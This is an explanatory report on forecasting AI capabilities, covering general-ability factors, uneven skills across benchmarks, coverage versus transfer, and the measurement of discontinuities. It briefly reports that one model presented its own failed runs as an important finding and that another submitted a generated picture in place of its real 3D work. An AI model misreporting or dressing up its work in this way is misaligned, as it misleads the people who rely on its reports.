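If every developer spends equally on both, the first four models might look like this:

| Model | Spending on maths, x | Spending on law, y | Maths score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 35 |
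| 2 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 50 | 45 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 60 | 50 |

The correlation is exactly 1, and a single factor explains 100% of the variation. A forecaster with only the scores would find that the law score is always 20 plus half the maths score. But there is no transfer, because a better maths score never improves the law score.

A fifth developer spends 5 on maths and only 1 on law. Its model scores 70 on maths, so the forecaster expects it to score 55 on law, but it scores 35.

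Krakauer's adjustment for release dates wouldn't have solved the problem. A rich company can spend more on every skill than a poor one in the same month, so its models will be above the trend on everything. Adjusting for size, as Kearns did, has a similar weakness because two models of the same size can differ in how much good training data they had. To tell whether models have one general ability or many separate skills, researchers need developers who put effort into one skill and not others, or experiments designed to do this.

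"Claudiness" may reflect uneven effort. Anthropic concentrated on coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. Burnham considers this slight evidence for the contingent world, and he gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries. Neither point is decisive, because work on coding could have improved Anthropic's models at maths without making them exceptional, and developers might buy specialised data even if training on it also improved other skills.

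Burnham suggests testing models on unusual tasks and checking whether general capability predicts the results. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

### The same argument about people

Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether intelligence is one general ability or many separate skills. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence", or g, to explain it. According to Krakauer's summary of the research, the largest component of people's test scores typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation. It also helps predict school results and job performance. Independently built sets of tests produce versions of g that correlate above 0.95.

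Most people accept the statistics but disagree about whether g is a real thing in the mind that causes good performance or just a useful summary of it. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce the same pattern. Suppose people have 1,000 small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests share about 250, so their scores have a correlation of about 250/500, or 0.5. With ten such tests, the largest component explains (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of the variation. That is within the range for real tests, even though this example includes no general ability.

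Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help each other grow. For example, learning to read makes it easier to learn history, and knowing some history makes reading easier. This would also produce a general factor without a single cause.

Both theories have plausible counterparts in language models. Nearly every benchmark requires a model to understand a question and follow instructions, which is a form of overlap. Transfer between skills during training would resemble mutualism. But models are a much worse sample than people for this kind of study. They are not independent, since developers build on earlier models and train on much of the same text. Developers also know the benchmarks and work to improve their models' scores.

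### What a forecaster can do with one number

A forecaster can use a general factor without knowing its cause, much as a doctor can use a patient's temperature before finding out what is wrong. Dhar and colleagues similarly argue that engineers can measure the breadth of a robot's athletic ability by testing how well it plays handball, badminton and polo, without supposing that it has some inner "athletic intelligence".

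Kearns tested how useful such summaries are for prediction. For each of the 19 question types, Kearns estimated models' abilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining type to work out how those abilities related to it, and then predicted the top 20%. Forecasters face a similar problem when they know how weaker models did and want to predict how stronger ones will do.

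| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 |
| Components, following Ruan and colleagues | 1.47 |
| Kearns's factors, which take size into account | 1.16 |

Scores on other tasks were therefore a much better guide than size. The difference between the two better methods could easily be due to chance. With Kearns's own method, the error was about 70 times larger for the worst question type than for the best. All 19 types come from the same collection, so the test doesn't show that the method would work for a task like managing a project.

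In a harder test, Ho and colleagues used the ECI to predict METR's time horizons, which are based on different tasks. It explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Some of that success comes from the wide range of release dates, since almost any two measures that rise over time will correlate. Still, forecasters can use the index to make reasonable guesses about a new model's scores on many benchmarks from its scores on a handful, and Epoch AI publishes curves for this.

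Epoch AI warns that the index may give highly specialised models low values even when they are very capable in their own field. A good score on most benchmarks can also hide a specific weakness. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, then gave some recent models tests that psychologists use on patients. In one test, the model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without searching the same box needlessly. On one version of it, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given the boxes as an image and 0.99 when also given a text description. The tests correlated with ordinary benchmarks but also measured something those benchmarks missed.

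A steady rise in the index also doesn't mean that models are improving by equal amounts. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A straight line on the chart is partly a product of the formula that determines the size of each step. Predicting when models will be able to do a particular job requires connecting the index to results on that job.

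The biggest risk is that developers change what they work on. If the real world is closer to Burnham's contingent world, the index has been a good guide because companies had the money to improve everything at once. He expects broad progress in that world to continue only as long as the investment does. If money became scarce and companies concentrated on coding, which already pays well, coding scores could keep rising while legal and medical skills did not improve. A forecaster who extended the old trend would then be wrong about most kinds of work, even if they were right about coding.

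## Where general models are uneven, and where their breadth comes from

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score, but a model with a high score can still fail at tasks that look easy. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" when a model's ability varies across tasks that people find similarly hard. People's abilities are uneven too, but we know roughly which human skills go together. Someone who can answer graduate-level science questions can almost certainly count the objects in a photograph. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading AI systems did well on expert science questions but struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks.

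The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training in how to use it. About half the consultants worked on 18 small tasks for launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher.

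The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, 19 percentage points more than those with GPT-4. The two assignments look like similar work for a consultant, yet GPT-4 greatly improved results on one and worsened them on the other. This suggests that skilled professionals couldn't reliably tell when to distrust the model. The researchers had chosen the second task because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks are.

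### Jaggedness in paid work

GPT-4 is far out of date, but later models have been just as uneven. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, including writing legal briefs and forecasting sales. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that expert graders compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, matched the professionals. The same model's best score on the Remote Labor Index, another test of paid work, was 2.5%.

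*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced this second test, which consists of 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including 3D models, floor plans, animations and data analysis. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the percentage of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

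GDPval gives the model all the necessary information, and much of the work is writing, whereas the Remote Labor Index requires dozens of file types, often made with professional design software. Scale AI analysed the early failures and found that 46% involved poor quality and 36% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and finding data.

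Scores have since risen quickly. The best system scored 2.5% at the launch in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 has the highest score on Scale AI's leaderboard, which doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2. Better testing conditions probably account for part of the rise. The first agents could spend $30 on each project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a limit of $50 for the newer models, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it improved.

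In the same analysis, the models succeeded at least as often on long projects as on short ones, so a time horizon can't summarise these results. A skilled professional can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but the models still can't. Yet they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours.

Jaggedness also makes progress harder to measure. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and operating 3D software is among the things current agents do worst. An automated judge may therefore overrate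 models most on the tasks where they are weakest.

Even a high score on these tests wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Epoch AI therefore tried models on its own staff's regular work, such as designing charts and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of its runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

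The models did best on coding and data analysis and worst on open-ended work that required judgment. A later round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Again, no model met the standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who worked on the consultants' experiment, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He writes that the model's weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors. When he asked for a website based on a famously hard literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game in which visitors rang bells. Its paper on company registration fees had a clever design but ran to 182 pages,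 because the model added an analysis for every criticism and cut nothing. These are one person's impressions, though they match what Epoch AI found on its own tasks.

A model can be uneven at any one time and still improve at nearly everything. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on over 6,000 work tasks. They found little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. Most progress was broad and continuous, which they compare to a rising tide. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, which excludes the animation and 3D modelling where the Remote Labor Index found some of the largest gaps.

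### Chess and Go

Narrow systems set a much higher standard than most office work does. In August 2025 Google and its data-science site Kaggle opened the Game Arena with a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. The models received the position as text and could not use a chess engine. A model that proposed an illegal move had three more tries before it lost the game. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost all four of its games this way. OpenAI's o3 won the tournament, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final, 4–0.

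Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, commented on the final and guessed that o3 played at about 1,200 and Grok 4 at about 800, which are ratings typical of casual players. Stockfish, the engine that AlphaZero beat in 2017, is now rated roughly 3,600 on lists for computer programs. If the scales were the same, o3 would be expected to score about one point per million games against Stockfish under the Elo formula. The scales differ and Carlsen was guessing, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Arena's chess rankings. Those rankings only compare language models with each other, so a high place is weak evidence of how a model would do against Stockfish.

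The type of network doesn't explain the weakness. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the same kind of network that language models use, on 10 million games with Stockfish's evaluation of each position. It had only 270 million weights and didn't look ahead, yet it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

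Training data seems to matter much more. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper from OpenAI, reports that the chess games in GPT-4's pre-training data were filtered to include only those between players rated at least 1,800. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated in 2023 that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1,750 when it continued the written record of a game. Many later chat models did much worse in informal tests, although they were better at most other things.

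Go shows a similar pattern. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2025) reports that ordinary language models struggled to play even at a beginner's level. Its researchers then trained a model on expert Go data mixed with general reasoning problems, and afterward applied reinforcement learning. The model played about as well as human professionals and explained its moves in words, while keeping its general reasoning ability. So a general-purpose model can learn to play Go well if its developers train it on the game. Strong Go engines still play well above the level of human professionals, and most developers have little commercial reason to try to match them.

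### The Mathematical Olympiad

In mathematics, general-purpose models caught up with specialised systems within a year. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 DeepMind used two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to proofs. A network proposed steps, a search explored them, and the programming language Lean checked the finished proof. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model, which suggested points and lines to add to the diagram, with a program that deduced what followed from them.

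Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. But people first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some proofs took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

In 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the contestants' time limits. The Olympiad's graders marked the Gemini model's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's.

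This is a striking change, but the systems on both sides of the comparison mixed specialised and general methods. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 both contained language models. Google trained its Gemini model on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions and added general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions. Specialised systems also improved. The company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle, which writes proofs in Lean, solved five of the same six problems. In 2025 general-purpose models therefore matched specialised systems on this contest but did not surpass them.

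School problems are no longer much of a test for the leading models. Alberto (2026) wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that refuting a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős had become "a piece of cake" for them. Faisal (2026) mentions in *ARC Prize 2026* a proof that OpenAI reported for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Alberto is exaggerating, and the proof is OpenAI's own claim, but both examples concern research problems rather than exercises with known answers.

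Mathematics may have gone so differently from chess because abilities improve mainly where developers invest. Both are suitable for reinforcement learning, since a computer can check the results. But mathematics is useful to science and engineering, and companies put a lot of work into it. A language model that plays chess at 2,800 would have few buyers because Stockfish is free.

Robots may be the next case. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 did better than most specialised robot-control systems on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. Anthropic also claims that Fable 5.2 improved on robot tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained". If independent tests confirm this, it will be much harder to attribute the model's breadth only to practice on each task.

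### Coverage or transfer

Two main explanations have been offered for how models became so broad. The coverage view is that developers add skills more or less one by one, while the transfer view is that training on some tasks also improves performance on others.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, argues in his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that the first language models became broad because the public web covers so many subjects. Once developers had used most of that text, progress took more work. To make a model good at an unusual programming language or a niche in finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of suitable data, then clean, deduplicate and rephrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many "RL gyms", simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng accepts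 that models generalise to a limited degree, and he expects piecemeal improvement to keep bringing rapid progress.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence"), draws a much more pessimistic conclusion. Its central example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which needed 60,000 years of simulated play after learning from human games. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed roughly 2,600 times as much.

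The essay then points to skills that lack huge datasets. Therapists rarely publish recordings of their sessions, and business negotiations happen in private. If a model needs thousands of times as much practice as a person, there may never be enough data for it to learn these skills. Conditions also change, and a model with fixed weights can't keep up with opponents who adapt.

The argument about missing data is good if coverage is the only source of breadth. But AlphaStar is weak evidence about language models because it was a narrow system that began with no knowledge outside its game. A language model can also adapt through in-context learning. The essay's claim that no language model had produced a single correct and novel idea is out of date if even a few of the mathematical results of 2026 hold up.

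The two views make different predictions:

| Test | Coverage view | Transfer view |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model only on mathematics | Mathematics improves, but little else does | Other kinds of reasoning also improve |
| Give it a kind of task that no developer has prepared for | Scores stay low until developers collect data | Scores rise as the model gets better at other things |
| Compare a public benchmark with a private test of the same skill | Larger gains on the public benchmark | Similar gains on both |
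| Stop investing in one skill | That skill stops improving | It continues to improve, perhaps more slowly |

Since correlations among benchmarks can't settle the matter, the best evidence comes from experiments that control the training data.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise?

The simplest kind of transfer is coping with a change in the rules. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The starting model solved 11.5% of the changed games. It solved 15.0% after reinforcement learning, but only 3.4% when it was instead trained further to imitate correct answers.

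They also trained models to follow directions through a city, using compass directions such as "north", then tested them with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on individual steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation reduced it to 1.3%. So the type of training matters a lot. But the changed versions were still the same card game and navigation task, so these results show transfer only between similar tasks.

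In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics didn't improve nearly as much elsewhere. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B only on mathematics, using reinforcement learning and imitation of worked solutions separately. Reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other areas, while imitation often made it worse in them.

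Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a limit to such transfer in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They assembled 92,000 problems in six areas and trained models on different combinations. Models got better at mathematics, code and science even when they practised on other areas. To improve much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they needed practice in the area itself. Cheng and colleagues point out that mathematics, code and science are common in pre-training data, while the other three areas are rarer.

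One explanation is that reinforcement learning makes models better at using what they learned in pre-training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found support for this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems when they had hundreds, so most of the ability was already there and reinforcement learning had made it more reliable. If this explanation is right, transfer in later training depends partly on what pre-training covered, and the two views conflict less than they first appear to.

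Some transfer also occurs within pre-training. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) trained similar models with and without computer code in the data. Adding code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% (relative). The gain is modest, but coverage alone doesn't predict it, since the tests didn't involve programming.

All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train on many more kinds of tasks, which could produce more transfer, but they rarely publish what happens when they leave one kind out of training. Outsiders have to test for transfer using tasks that they hope are new to the models.

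### ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known attempt to provide such tasks. Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, released it in March 2026 to test the learning efficiency in his definition of intelligence. It consists of 135 small turn-based games. The model receives no instructions, so it has to try actions, see what changes, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way through several levels. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people who had never seen the games solved all of them.

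For each level that a model completes, the score depends on how many actions it needed:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions, a model that needed 20 scores 25%, and one that needed 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Only actions in the game count, so the time a model spends thinking between moves doesn't affect its score.

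ARC Prize planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many actions as the human player. Under the formula, completing a level just within that limit earns (1/5)², or 4%, so a total of 0.50% means that a model completed hardly any levels. The squaring makes later progress look faster than it was, because halving the number of actions can quadruple the score.

| Model | Reported | Score in ARC Prize's standard setup |
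|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, later revised | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | By July | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview originally ranked first in the launch results with 0.37%, but ARC Prize later revised the figure for Opus 4.6. The scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are from Alberto's article, and the December scores are from Faisal's. Changes in how ARC Prize ran the tests could explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it.

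ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra, on the same games and the same day. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its earlier reasoning, and the software condensed long histories so that the model could reuse its work.

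The scores of 0.50% in March and 99.9% in September therefore come from different setups as well as different models. The setup can greatly change a score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with similar features, compared with 7.8% in ARC Prize's test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In the December results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the Standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter. The 62.7% figure is better for showing a trend over time or ranking companies.

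The 99.9% is still a real result. Chollet objects to software that contains knowledge about the benchmark, but he accepts general settings available to every customer. The distinction matters because a harness built for particular games can produce high scores without any generality. In one test, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-designed harness, then 0% on an unfamiliar one.

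Astra's results also suggest that poor memory between moves had held it back more than poor reasoning about any single move. With the Standard harness, more reasoning before each move raised its score from 38.6% at the medium setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored above 98% at both settings.

### What the rise on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence for

Supporters of the transfer view can point out that the scored games are not public and that the models received no instructions. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's success to better logical reasoning, and observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into short sets of rules in its own notation. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which is a serious problem for the claim that AI always needs thousands of times as much practice as people. Under Chollet's definition, though, the enormous amount of training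 before the first game also counts, and a person starts with far less.

Supporters of coverage can reasonably reply that the type of game was familiar, even though the games themselves were new. ARC Prize had published the format and 25 example games, so developers could have made thousands of similar ones to train on. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after that, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, so nobody outside the company knows whether it trained the model on games like these.

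Witness, a private benchmark by Guanghan Ning, offers a partial check because it also consists of interactive puzzle games, but developers haven't seen it. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and scored about the same as Fable 5 and Kimi K3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results fit training on data for this type of game, although they can't show what data Anthropic used.

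The coverage view predicts this difference between public and private tests. However, the evidence comes from one small benchmark and one model, and Opus 5 still improved on the benchmark. Most plausibly, models transfer skills well between similar games and less well when the combination of rules is unusual.

It is less clear how much of this carries over beyond games. Purpose-built systems can also do well on ARC Prize's puzzles. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, the previous version. The team Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.6%. Fable 5.2, which leads the Standard results with 81.2%, didn't meet Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Playing unfamiliar games efficiently is a much broader skill than playing chess, but a forecaster who wants to know when a model will be able to plan a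 research project still has to test it on that task.

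## What counts as a discontinuity

To call an advance a jump, a forecaster needs an earlier trend to compare it with. The best ARC-AGI-3 score in the standard setup rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, but the benchmark was new in March 2026, so nobody knows how fast scores would have risen before then.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above what people would have expected from extrapolating past progress. The discontinuity's size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. In AI Impacts' example, the rating of the best chess program jumped in 2007 by as much as it would normally have gained in a bit over five years.

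AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, also subtracts the time that actually passed:

size in years = (new value − old value) / past gain per year − years since the old value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, that is 200/2 = 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years.

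The chess example shows how much judgment goes into these numbers. A later case study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, uses the same Swedish rating list and describes what appears to be the same jump, but dates it to 2008 and puts its size at four years. Better software caused only part of the jump, because the Swedish testers also moved some programs to a much faster computer at about the time a strong new version of the program Rybka took the lead.

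### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends, from the length of bridges to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It called a jump "large" if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the past rate, and "robust" if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

| Size of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 |
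| 100 years or more | 15 |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 12 |

Just ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of the same weight of TNT.

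Grace (2020) estimates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a trend has, on average, about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump each year, or roughly 1% each decade. That is probably too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps. They also followed some trends only briefly, so they may have missed a few jumps. Grace found jumps more common than she had expected, "though still not that common".

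*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count posted on the forum LessWrong, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. The author supposes at one point that only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the figure to 8%.

Only two of AI Impacts' trends concerned AI: the chess list and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Neither had a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet was a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on only two years of earlier results.

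From this record, AI Impacts infers a low starting probability for a large jump near AGI. It then considers reasons AGI might be an exception, including arguments from human evolution and the idea that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. It isn't convinced by any of them, though it treats the question as open. Grace (2018) announced the collection in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, where she wrote that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the question gave a sudden, local takeoff a substantial probability.

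The size of a historical jump can also depend heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, from the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that fits this acceleration.

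The choice of measure matters just as much. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

### Jumps, changes of slope and fast trends

People often use "sudden" for several different patterns. Here are three invented ones, all for a measure that goes from 100 to 156 in four years:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
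|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 100 | 108 | 140 | 148 | 156 |
| Change of slope | 100 | 108 | 124 | 140 | 156 |
| Fast but steady | 100 | 114 | 128 | 142 | 156 |

With the jump, the measure gains 8 points in every year except year 2, when it gains 32, a discontinuity of 32/8 − 1 = 3 years. With the change of slope, the yearly gain doubles from 8 to 16 after year 1 and stays there. With the fast but steady trend, the gain is always 14, so extending the line from the first two years would have given a correct forecast.

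A forecaster needs to correct old forecasts only once after a jump, but after a change of slope those forecasts become more wrong each year. If each pattern continues, the measure in year 8 will be 188 with the jump, 212 on the steady trend and 220 with the change of slope.

Missing data can make a change of slope look like a jump. If nobody had measured years 2 and 3 in the second row, the formula would give (156 − 108)/8 − 3 = 3 years, the same as for the real jump.

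The calendar time until a milestone is also separate from whether progress is discontinuous. Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour and doubles every four months. It will reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, after 7.4 doublings, or roughly two and a half years. That is very soon for such a large change, but it involves no discontinuity. Progress can also jump while the milestone is still decades away.

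Real trends often combine a jump with a change of slope. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year until the late 1980s. One new material then raised the record by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at that rate, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. The printing press seems to have mainly changed the slope. After it arrived, book production in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104.

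Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should also look for faster progress afterwards.

### A worked example on the Epoch Capabilities Index

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI has re-estimated its index several times, and has put o1-preview at 135.2, 135.8 and 135.9. Using the highest value, we can compare it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130.0 and came out in June 2024:

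1. The gain was 135.9 − 130.0 = 5.9 points.
2. Up to April 2024, the best score had risen by about 8.3 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. At that rate, 5.9 points is about 0.7 years of progress.
3. But from GPT-4, at 125.8 in March 2023, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gain was 4.2 points in 464 days, or 3.3 points a year. At that rate, 5.9 points is about 1.8 years of progress.
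4. The two releases were 84 days apart, or 0.23 years. Subtracting this leaves a discontinuity of about 0.5 years on the first rate and 1.6 years on the second.

The same model release is therefore about three times as large a jump with one baseline as with the other. The 8.3-point rate includes the rapid rise from DeepMind's Gopher, which scored 104 in December 2021, to GPT-4. The 3.3-point rate covers only the slow period that followed, when GPT-4 led the index for about a year, which Epoch AI says is longer than any model has led since. A forecaster could reasonably prefer the longer record because it contains more data, or the shorter one because it is more recent.

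Neither result comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But at 8.3 points a year, a single release would have to gain about 83 points to meet it. The total rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was about 36 points. In a field that moves this quickly, a jump worth one or two years of progress can matter a great deal to a forecaster and still be far too small for AI Impacts' list.

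### The change of slope in 2024

Epoch AI reported that the index began rising about 90% faster, which is a change in slope rather than a jump. It fitted two straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the slope changed on 8 April 2024, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5.

| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the change | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
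| Points a year after the change | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Date of the change | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Progress very probably sped up, since even the low end of Epoch's range for the ratio of the two rates is 1.3. The two-line fit also beat a single line in 80% to 90% of 2,000 resampled versions of the data, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra line. But Epoch didn't compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve, on which progress speeds up continuously rather than at a particular date.

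Epoch AI's April 2026 report, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, compared several curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures it examined had sped up, and a pair of independent straight lines made the best predictions across those three. This method couldn't have found a jump, because the researchers required the two lines to meet.

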